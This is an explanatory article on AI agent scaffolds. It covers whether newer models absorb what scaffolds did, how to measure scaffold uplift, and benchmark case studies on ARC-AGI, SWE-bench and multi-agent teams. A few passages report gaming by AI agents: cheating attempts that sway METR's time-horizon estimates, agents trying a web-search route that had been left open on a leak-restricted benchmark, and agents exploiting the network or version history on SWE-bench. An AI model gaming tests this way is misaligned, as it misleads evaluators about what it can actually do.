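A company's refund procedure could go into the weights, since it is only text and the model can follow it, but training it in usually isn't worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that the procedure fills 3,000 tokens, input costs $5 per million tokens, and tokens that the scaffold resends cost a tenth of that. Keeping the procedure in the context for a 20-turn task then costs about 4 cents. If retraining and retesting the model cost $2,000, and the procedure changed every month, training would pay off only above about 46,000 refunds a month.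 The comparison always depends on how often people use a procedure and how soon it changes.

Step-by-step reasoning, which developers trained into models early, is useful to nearly everyone and doesn't go out of date. General instructions to a coding agent are similar. McAteer reports that an Anthropic engineer said the team had recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. Customers still need to supply the instructions Anthropic couldn't have known, such as which test suite to run before a release. Programmers often put these in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads.

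Agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, extend this to many procedures. A skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts. At the start of a task, the scaffold shows the model only each skill's name and a short description, and the model opens the full instructions when it needs them. The descriptions of a hundred skills, at 50 tokens each, take up only 5,000 tokens. Training can improve how the model decides when to open a skill, while the skill's contents stay on disk, where the company can correct them in a minute.

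Agents can write such files as well as read them. In their survey, Hou and colleagues describe a broad move from fixed sets of tools to libraries of skills that agents build themselves, and from fixed rules to rules that agents revise after feedback. Such systems learn after release without any change to the weights. Hou and colleagues also allow for the reverse, where an ability begins in a file and a developer later trains it into the model.

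Patel doubts that a model can build up new skills by leaving itself notes, just as a person can't learn the saxophone from written notes. That seems right for skills like an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. It matters much less for handling refunds, because the model can already read an order, compare dates and write a polite email. It only needs to know which steps the company follows, and in what sequence.

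### Whether new scaffolds appear as fast as old ones disappear

Some engineers think that absorption never reduces the amount of scaffold for long. McAteer describes a cycle in which developers train a model inside a scaffold, the model absorbs part of it, and engineers delete that part. The cycle then repeats with the next thing the model can't do. In this account, it ends with a scaffold that manages human attention, with rules for when an agent may interrupt someone and which decisions it can make alone. In August 2026 McAteer predicted that every company building AI agents would offer such rules within a year.

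The history of programming contests fits the first half of this account, because other teams built new selection loops within months of o3 doing without most of o1-ioi's. But the new loops mostly served other models or aimed at higher scores, so they don't show that the old functions had moved back outside the model. Anthropic's application builder suggests the opposite, because its engineer mostly removed parts as the models improved.

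Nobody has reliably measured whether scaffolds are growing or shrinking overall, and it is unclear what to count. A single line of code that starts a thousand agents may do more than a long list of rules for one. Counting lines would also combine parts that change in different ways. Instructions on how to do a task tend to disappear as models improve, and people then write new ones for harder tasks. Access controls, logs and connections to private data usually multiply as agents take on more work, because each new system an agent can reach needs a connection and someone has to decide what the agent may do there.

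## Measuring how much a scaffold still adds to a newer model

An experiment can test absorption more directly than a count of how much scaffolding engineers write. The experimenter runs two successive models on the same tasks, with and without the same scaffold, and compares the uplift each model gets from it. The uplift is s − b, where s is the model's score with the scaffold and b is its score without it.

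Suppose the scaffold raises the older model from 30% to 55% and the newer one from 80% to 88%. The uplift has fallen from 25 points to 8, which looks as if the newer model had absorbed most of the scaffold. But the newer model failed only 20% of the tasks to begin with, so no scaffold could have added more than 20 points. A fairer measure is the share of failures that the scaffold removes:

$$f = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

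This gives 25/70, or 36%, for the older model and 8/20, or 40%, for the newer one. The scaffold removes a slightly larger share of the newer model's failures, which are probably the harder tasks.

The corrected figure can also be misleading, because scaffolds turn some right answers into wrong ones. As in Zhang's formula for self-revision, let r be the share of failures that the scaffold fixes and h the share of successes that it spoils. Suppose a scaffold fixes half of any model's failures and spoils 5% of its successes. It adds 33.5 points to a model that scores 30% and 6 points to one that scores 80%, but lowers the score of a model at 95% by about 2 points. The net share of failures removed drops from 48% for the first model to 30% for the second, even though r and h are the same for both. It is therefore best to report r and h separately.

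### Other things that change the uplift

Chance alone can make scaffolds seem to help stronger models less. If a model is unlucky in its bare run, its baseline is too low and its uplift too high. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this effect. When someone plots uplift against the baseline and fits a line, the slope tends towards

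$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

Here β is the true effect of a model's ability on the uplift, and λ is the share of the variation in baselines that comes from real differences in ability. If λ is 0.8 and β is zero, the slope is −0.2, so the uplift seems to fall by 2 points for every 10-point rise in the baseline. Measuring each model's ability on other tasks corrects this error.

Errors in the test matter more as models get better. If mistakes in the answer key make a tenth of the tasks impossible, the highest achievable score is 90%, so a rise from 80% to 88% removes four-fifths of the fixable failures. Leaked answers raise the newer model's unscaffolded score and leave the scaffold little to add, which looks just like absorption.

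A scaffold may also suit the older model better because its builders tuned it to that model's weaknesses. For example, the worked examples in Medprompt helped GPT-4 but hurt o1-preview. Training a model on a particular scaffold can also raise or lower the uplift, depending on whether the test uses the same tools.

Scaffolds also usually use more computation than a plain call to the model, so a fair baseline gives the bare model the same amount. Huang and colleagues did this by taking a majority vote over several of the model's answers.

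Finally, the result can depend on how the testers score cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (the length of task the model completes half the time) at about 11 hours when counting cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR believes a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so an apparent uplift from a scaffold could come from a change in how often the model cheats.

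### Removing one part at a time

A better test is to run each model with and without a single scaffold component, keeping the budget equal. The experimenter also needs to read the newer model's transcripts to find out whether it now does by itself what the component did.

| | The newer model shows the behaviour unprompted | The newer model doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the component costs little | The model has probably absorbed the function | Something else made the component unnecessary |
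| Removing the component costs a lot | The model has absorbed part of the function at most | The model hasn't absorbed the function |

Anthropic's context resets belong in the top right cell because the newer model stopped quitting early. In the invoice task, the component might be a rule that searches the notes column for refunds. If a newer model finds the refund without the rule, and its transcript shows that it searched the column itself, it has probably absorbed the rule's function. The experimenter could confirm this by hiding the column from the model's search tool and checking whether the errors return.

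Removing parts of a scaffold one at a time can hide the value of parts that do the same job. For example, a comparison with a control total and a second model that reviews the sum may catch the same mistakes, so accuracy stays the same if either check is removed but drops a lot if both are.

### Supplied procedures on ARC-AGI-3

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, came close to this design with four scaffolds and two generations of OpenAI models. All four used Codex and gave the model a shell, files and Python. They differed in how much procedure they supplied:

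1. The general scaffold told the model to keep working until it had finished.
2. The second scaffold changed that one instruction, telling the model to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody answered the reports. A script merely reminded the model of its goal and told it to continue.
3. The third also took over the decision to restart a lost game. The model already had the rule for this in its description of the environment, but now a script carried it out.
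4. The specialised scaffold organised the records by level and attempt, handled restarts, and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. It supplied no extra game rules or solutions.

The models played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, usually three times each. The score depends on the levels a model completed and how few actions it needed relative to a human reference.

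| Model and reasoning effort | General | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialised | Uplift, general to specialised | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 25.6 points | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 20.7 points | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 21.4 points | 73% |
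| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 8.3 points | 79% |

From the first row to the last, the uplift falls by two-thirds, but the share of the shortfall removed by the specialised scaffold more than doubles. Someone who looked only at the uplift would conclude that the procedures did little to help the newer model.

The two scaffolds used different amounts of computation, though. The specialised scaffold cost about seven times as much as the general one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but only 1.7 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Rodionov therefore can't separate the value of the procedures from the value of the extra computation. A model that gets further in a game also plays for longer, so some of the spending may be a result of success.

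The scripted restarts are easier to interpret because they change one component and add no information. They raised GPT-5.5's score at high effort by 11 points but tripled the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, they added 7 points for 11% more cost, so extra computation is a less likely explanation for that gain. At maximum effort, the gain was only 2.4 points, which could be chance with so few repetitions. So the newer model seems to have absorbed this function only in part, if at all.

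Leaks were also a risk, since the games are public. Rodionov replaced the games' names with random aliases and restricted internet access, but an audit found that in 15 of 8,424 task runs, agents had tried to use a web search route that was still open. Rodionov discarded every round in which this happened.

The instruction to stop and report also helped in seven of eight comparisons on mazes not used to design it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, its effects were small and mixed.

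### Scaffolds that one model builds for another

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had a new scaffold built for each run, so none was tuned to an older model. A "builder" model received 195 sample questions with answers and wrote software of its own design around a "target" model. The researchers then tested the result on 3,900 questions about what people in a story or scene believe or want. In the 57 of 72 runs that used GPT-5.4-mini as the target, every scaffold raised accuracy, and the average rose from 48.8% to 76.3%.

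Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a much stronger baseline. These runs allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, bare | GPT-5.4-mini, with scaffold | Gemini 3.5 Flash, bare | Gemini 3.5 Flash, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |
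| Average | 48.8% | 75.0% | 76.1% | 87.1% |

On average, the scaffolds added 26 points to the weaker model's score and 11 to the stronger one's, but they removed similar shares of the two models' failures, 51% and 46%. Qian and colleagues call this pattern a "headroom law", meaning that scaffolds add the most where a model has the most room to improve. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because removing the same share of failures adds more points to a model that fails more often.

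The averages are similar, but the results differ widely between benchmarks. BigToM accounts for 96% of Gemini's gain. On the other three benchmarks together, the scaffolds removed more than 40% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures but only about 5% of Gemini's, and they lowered Gemini's score on two of the three.

BigToM is unusual because its questions follow a pattern that ordinary code can exploit. In the GPT-5.4-mini runs that logged how each answer was produced, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of the BigToM questions without using the target model. The uplift on BigToM therefore mostly measures the builder's rules and shows little about what either target could do.

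The results for the other three benchmarks fit the idea that a stronger model needs less help, but they aren't direct evidence of absorption because the two target models come from different developers and aren't successive generations.

### Differences between one scaffold and another

Many studies compare scaffolds with each other instead of with a bare model. For *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in six scaffolds on 106 tasks, such as repairing a program or turning a sales table into a memo. In the May 2026 version, average scores by scaffold ranged from 52.4 with OpenClaw to 76.2 with NanoBot.

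Each of the two scores behind this 23.8-point range is an average over all eight models, though McAteer describes the range as what happens when the scaffold changes and the model stays the same. The scores also include another model's judgment of how well the agent worked. The completion rate alone ranged from 60.0% to 81.6%.

Yao and colleagues found that stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds. This suggests that these models cope better with awkward tools or poor instructions, though scores near the top of a scale also have less room to vary.

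The same model can still score very differently with different scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 33.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Mini-SWE-Agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a software repair benchmark on which the choice of scaffold changed scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4).

METR (2026) found no such difference when it compared its own scaffolds with the companies' coding products. One of its scaffolds is a simple loop named after ReAct. In the other, Triframe, one agent advises, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the best one.

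METR measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and for GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it probably did a little worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

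The products may have been at a disadvantage, because their designers expect a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Still, the result suggests that elaborate prompts and to-do lists added little on long software tasks with generous budgets. It doesn't show that these models could do the tasks with a plain model call, because METR's simple loop is still a scaffold with tools.

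### When more agents stop helping

Teams of agents are a special case, because dividing the work has drawbacks of its own. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up. They kept the prompts, tools and total number of steps equal, so a larger team had fewer steps per agent.

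In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised average accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could study different sources in parallel. In a Minecraft crafting task, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and agents working independently cut the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while the teams spent their steps dividing up work that had to happen in sequence.

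Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to all the results. It implies that the benefit of adding agents varies as

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

where z is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at z = 0.17, or about 45% accuracy. If that is right, teams will stop paying off on more and more tasks as models improve, even if no model learns to coordinate by itself. The cost of coordination stays while the failures it could fix become rarer.

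The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. Yang and Shi point out that the interaction it is based on fails a stricter statistical test that Kim and colleagues ran themselves. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the baseline.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service, using a team made up of a planner, an agent with access to the database and an adviser on company policy. By the rule, the team should have helped in the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but it did 13 and 22 points worse. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the team was seriously handicapped, because the planner couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent followed its orders to change records exactly only a quarter of the time. A better-designed team might have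 done better.

### Why scaffolds seem to matter both less and more

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between the kinds of help a scaffold gives. Some parts of a scaffold compensate for general weaknesses that developers tend to train away, such as answering too quickly or forgetting a plan. In the runs by Qian and colleagues, scaffolds that forced GPT-5.4-mini to reason step by step scored less than one point higher than those that didn't. The two groups differed in other ways, but the result fits evidence that prompting models to reason step by step has become less useful since 2022.

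Procedures for a particular task stay useful longer. The rules for BigToM worked equally well with both target models because code produced most of the answers. Those rules can remain useful however good the model gets, because they take little compute and are exact for that one test.

Context handling also still matters, as McAteer's example of compaction and retained reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 shows. A better model can often do more with the same material. Rodionov had models work through seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 2 points at extra high effort, though results at maximum effort were mixed. The benefit of extra context can therefore grow from one model generation to the next.

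Rodionov's restart rule is harder to classify. It applies to one set of games, but the model already had the rule and the means to follow it, so the script only ensured that the model followed it reliably. A later model could learn that reliability from general training in following instructions, without practising on these games.

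## Does scaffolded performance predict the next model?

If later models learn to do what today's scaffolds do, a current model's score with a scaffold should indicate what later models will soon achieve without one. To predict whether the next model will have a dangerous ability, someone could then test the current model with the best possible scaffold.

The hypothesis is that whatever the best scaffold gets from today's model, a plain call will get from a model released soon afterwards. Let S be the scaffolded score on date t, and b(d) the best bare score on date d. The lag is the time until a bare model first matches the scaffold:

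$$L = \min\{\ell \ge 0 : b(t+\ell) \ge S\}$$

If bare models took many generations to match a scaffolded score, that would refute the hypothesis. A short lag isn't enough to confirm it, because models improve for many reasons and would have matched most scores eventually. A better test uses two benchmarks on which the bare model scores 30%. Suppose a scaffold raises the score to 55% on one and to 33% on the other. The scaffold's gains help predict progress if the next bare models improve more on the first benchmark, but not if they improve equally on both. The public evidence is mostly single cases without this comparison.

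### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o alone solved about 5% of these puzzles. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, spent six days building a scaffold that got 50% from the same model:

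1. The scaffold showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text formats, along with hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.
2. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs that tried to carry out the rule.
3. The scaffold ran the programs on the example pairs, picked the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o what each had actually produced. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revisions.
4. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer, and the scaffold submitted the top three.

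The result comes from 100 puzzles, so its standard error is about 5 points. Revision alone raised the score from 37% to 50%. Doubling the number of programs raised it by only about 3 points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt saw expensive runs like this as advance warning, because a method that can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour will probably be far cheaper within a few years. Greenblatt also gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would do substantially better on ARC-AGI.

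Six months later, OpenAI had a preview of o3 ready for testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 82.8% on the public puzzles, from which Greenblatt had drawn the 100. On a less exposed set, it scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle. A scaffold by the programmer Jeremy Berman had already reached 53.6% on the less exposed set. According to ARC Prize, Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions per puzzle, each round building on the best functions from the previous one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 14%.

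ARC Prize guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, much as these scaffolds searched through programs. If so, o3 had absorbed a version of the search, but without Python to test the candidates. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. A simpler explanation could account for part of the score, because OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

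The preview also wasn't quite a bare model, because even the cheaper run drew six samples per puzzle. The six-month lag runs only to the preview's demonstration, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

A more expensive run of the preview drew 1,024 samples per puzzle and scored 87.5%, at $4,560 per puzzle. That run is itself close to a scaffold, so it gives a second lag to measure. A year later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 86.2% by OpenAI's figures, about one point lower.

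### Poetiq's loop on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built a refinement loop for it, in which a model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries to improve it. According to Chollet and colleagues, who verified the result, the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. The best plain model at the time was Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

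ARC Prize (2025) predicted that general refinements of this kind would eventually move "behind the API". *ARC-AGI-3* made a similar forecast months later. All the loops ARC Prize had seen by then were specialised, and it expected the best scores on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and from checkers outside the model.

Models without a scaffold caught up within two months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, released the same month, scored 52.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored between 69% and 75%, according to IntuitionLabs. By the end of February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle, less than half of what Poetiq's loop had cost to score 54%. GPT-5.5 later scored 85%.

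These results fit ARC Prize's prediction, but they don't all show absorption, because Deep Think may run its own search on Google's servers.

The short lag is also less impressive than it looks, because bare scores were rising very fast. GPT-5.2 scored 35 points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had scored 17.6%, while Poetiq's loop had added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro. A bare model would probably have passed 54% at about the same time even without Poetiq's loop.

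Meanwhile, scaffolds kept raising the scores of newer models. The Decoder reported that Poetiq's loop reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2. Imbue (2026) used an evolution-based loop to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same puzzles from 88.1% to 95.1%, at $8.71 per puzzle. Imbue's loop solved 59% of the puzzles the model had failed without it, compared with 33% for Poetiq's loop on Gemini 3 Pro.

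### Models that had practised on similar puzzles

The later models may have done well because they saw ARC-AGI material in training, rather than because of anything to do with refinement. ARC-AGI files store each colour as a number. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers, yet the model's reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. It had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material.

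*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model on puzzles like those in a benchmark. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, software checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that almost any test puzzle would resemble one the model had practised. The model would then have little need to propose and refine solutions during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident, but can't tell how much this raised the scores.

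The cause matters a great deal for judging whether the next model can handle unfamiliar puzzles, though it doesn't matter for predicting that model's score on ARC-AGI-2. As of March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although that benchmark also tests other abilities.

Practising on a benchmark's puzzles and absorbing a search can also be the same process. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) built a system called SOAR, in which a model searches for programs that solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, trains on its own attempts, and then repeats the cycle. A program that fails its puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, the one whose answers are the grids it produced. Relabelling failures this way turns nearly every attempt into a training example. Open models solved up to 52% of the puzzles with SOAR, but they were still using the search when they did. SOAR therefore shows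 that training on a search's output can improve a model, but not that the model can then do without the search.

### The slower catch-up on SWE-bench

Software repair gives evidence against the hypothesis, or at least its strongest form. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two sets of SWE-bench results over time. The first is for the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop, which stands in for the bare model here. The second is for the strongest model in the best scaffold that anyone outside the institute had built for it.

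The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The institute also found that the newest models in the simple loop had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. So on this benchmark, the best scaffold's performance predicted that of a later model rather than the next one.

The lag in months was still fairly short. In 2024 the best scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. A minimal agent had beaten that by July 2025, when SWE-bench announced that its mini-SWE-agent, written in 100 lines of Python, had scored 65%. This is compatible with the institute's finding because companies release new models every few months, and two generations can fit into half a year.

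The institute's most recent tests showed the two lines converging. It couldn't tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard problems, or scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the latest models. Later results also suggest convergence. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared OpenAI's Codex with a scaffold that offers only a command line, on a related benchmark. Codex's advantage was about 25 points for GPT-5 and 4 points for GPT-5.4. But the smallest version of GPT-5.4 still scored 52.1% in Codex and 37.4% with the command line, so the convergence is mostly limited to the strongest models.

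| Benchmark | Scaffolded score | Later score with little or no scaffold | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search: 50%, June 2024 | o3 preview: 82.8%, December 2024 | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview with 1,024 samples: 87.5%, December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 86.2%, December 2025 | A little over 12 months, if the trend continued |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop: 54%, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6: 69–75%, February 2026 | At most 2 months |
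| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the best scaffold: 62.2%, 2024 | mini-SWE-agent: 65%, July 2025 | Less than a year |

The programming Olympiad belongs with these cases, since o3 with a simple selection rule later beat o1-ioi and its elaborate scaffold.

### A forecast and its outcome

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores about a year ahead, with and without a good scaffold. Its "low-elicitation" forecast used results from one simple scaffold, which gave the model a shell, Python and a file editor. Its "high-elicitation" forecast added the best public results from any scaffold. The choice of scaffold made a large difference at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple one.

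They assumed that the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, rise in a straight line over time. The success rate on a benchmark then follows an S-shaped curve in the rating. For a release date x, this gives

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(e\,(c\,x + d) + f\big)$$

where σ is the S-curve, which runs from 0 to 1, and c, d, e and f are constants fitted to past models.

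| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Best model released by then | Forecast date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | January 2028 |
| Best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% | March 2026 |

The 76.8% comes from a test of many models in mini-SWE-agent, described in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). The 80.9% is Anthropic's own figure for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, as listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. On that list, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model to pass 87%, in April 2026.

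Pimpale and colleagues were somewhat too optimistic about the best scaffolds and far too pessimistic about simple ones. They expected a gap of 33 points between the two, but it was about 4. Their forecast for the best scaffolds was closer to what a simple scaffold achieved in early 2026 (10 points too high) than their forecast for simple scaffolds was (23 points too low). This is good evidence for the hypothesis, and stronger evidence than a short lag, because it compares the scaffolded scores with an extrapolation from unscaffolded ones.

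The comparison is imperfect, partly because Mini-SWE-agent differs from the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, which stopped after 50 messages. Developers' own figures also don't necessarily come from the best possible scaffold, so the real gap may have been wider than 4 points. Pimpale and colleagues warned that they hadn't modelled the rise of reasoning models, which could make progress faster than they expected. That omission partly supports the hypothesis, because reasoning training taught models to do some of the extra computation that scaffolds used to arrange.

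As of September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. That is at least 16 months before the forecast date for 90%. Some of that score may not reflect skill at repairing code, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents with an unrestricted command line can exploit the network or a project's version history.

### Scaffolds measured in training compute

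Another way to estimate the lag is to work out how much bigger a bare model would have to be to match a scaffold. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They define it as follows:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the enhancement.
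2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would train a model to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. The gain is C′/C.

For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. Most of the scaffolds, prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5.

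| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer, compared with a plain call |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent called LATS, on short programming tasks | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers, on maths | More than 26 | 200 times |
| Toolformer, on facts, maths and dates | More than 20 | About the same |

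These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often give only a lower bound. A gain of 20 on a maths benchmark also doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training, because more training helps with nearly everything.

The gain becomes a lag once we know how fast training computation grows. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubles about every nine months for large models, which gives

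$$L \approx 9 \text{ months} \times \log_2(C'/C)$$

A gain of 5 then corresponds to a lag of about 21 months, and a gain of 20 to about 39. If computation instead grows fourfold each year, the lags are about 14 and 26 months. The observed lags on ARC-AGI and SWE-bench were mostly under a year, although nobody has calculated the compute-equivalent gain of the scaffolds used there. If their gains were similar, larger training runs can't explain how quickly bare models caught up, and developers must have improved the training through absorption, better methods in general or practice on similar tasks.

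For safety testing, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. They suggest this because anyone can add a scaffold to a model after its release, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. The short lags are a further reason for a buffer, because the developer's next model may reach the scaffolded level without a scaffold.

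### When the score is a good guide

A scaffolded score is most likely to predict the next models' performance when the method is general, software can check its results during training, and successful runs can be collected in large numbers without too much compute. Greenblatt's revision step meets all three conditions. Showing a model what its program did and letting it try again is useful in any kind of programming, tests can score the outcome, and one revision takes little compute.

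Other parts of the same scaffold were specific to ARC-AGI. Greenblatt wrote separate prompts for puzzles in which the grid changes size, and designed text formats that made the grids easier for GPT-4o to read. Greenblatt warned that such work can raise an ARC-AGI score enormously without helping on more realistic tasks. Like the code that answered the BigToM questions, these parts are a poor guide to what future models will be able to do.

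The cost of running a scaffold matters because training needs many successful runs. At list prices, running Poetiq's loop once on each of 100,000 training puzzles would cost $3.1 million. Running the o3 preview with 1,024 samples on the same puzzles would cost $456 million. Developers pay less than list price and can train on a cheaper version of a search, but an ordinary model may take longer to match a result that costs thousands of dollars per task.

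A scaffolded score that depends on an outside check can greatly overstate how well the next model will do without that check. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, and its scaffold allows up to ten independent attempts, stopping when a grader accepts an answer. The scaffolded model will succeed about 89% of the time, but the next model might succeed only 30% of the time with one attempt and no grader. If the developer can use the same grader in training, though, the scaffolded score is a good sign that the task is trainable, because a 20% success rate gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from.

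The gain from scaffolding is also a much weaker indicator when it is small. On Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% for simple scaffolds and 66% for the best ones, a far smaller gap than on SWE-bench. They attribute the small gap to how little work anyone had done on scaffolds for Cybench. A scaffold may add almost nothing because its builders did not try very hard, so the next model may still improve a lot.

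## Telling a limit of the model from a limit of its test setup

A low score can also mean that the test setup removed something the model needed. The setup delivers the task to the model and collects its answer, and it includes the prompt, context handling, tools, output length limit and settings. A fault in any of these can lower the score just as a missing ability would. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case.

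### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 of them, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing companies' models, and reserves 55 for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move at a time, using a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan these paths so that the ghosts hold switches open.

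Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what players learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a person typically needs h moves for level l and the model needs a, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\big((h/a)^2,\; 1.15\big)$$

A model that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

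In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. A model that clears only the first level, using five times as many moves as people do, scores about 0.2%. A model can therefore score near zero despite some success on the early levels.

### The rule against scaffolds and the Duke test

At launch, *ARC-AGI-3* barred scaffolds from the official leaderboard. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The Foundation wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, excluding the work of people who had prepared a system for these games. To show how much such work can add, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

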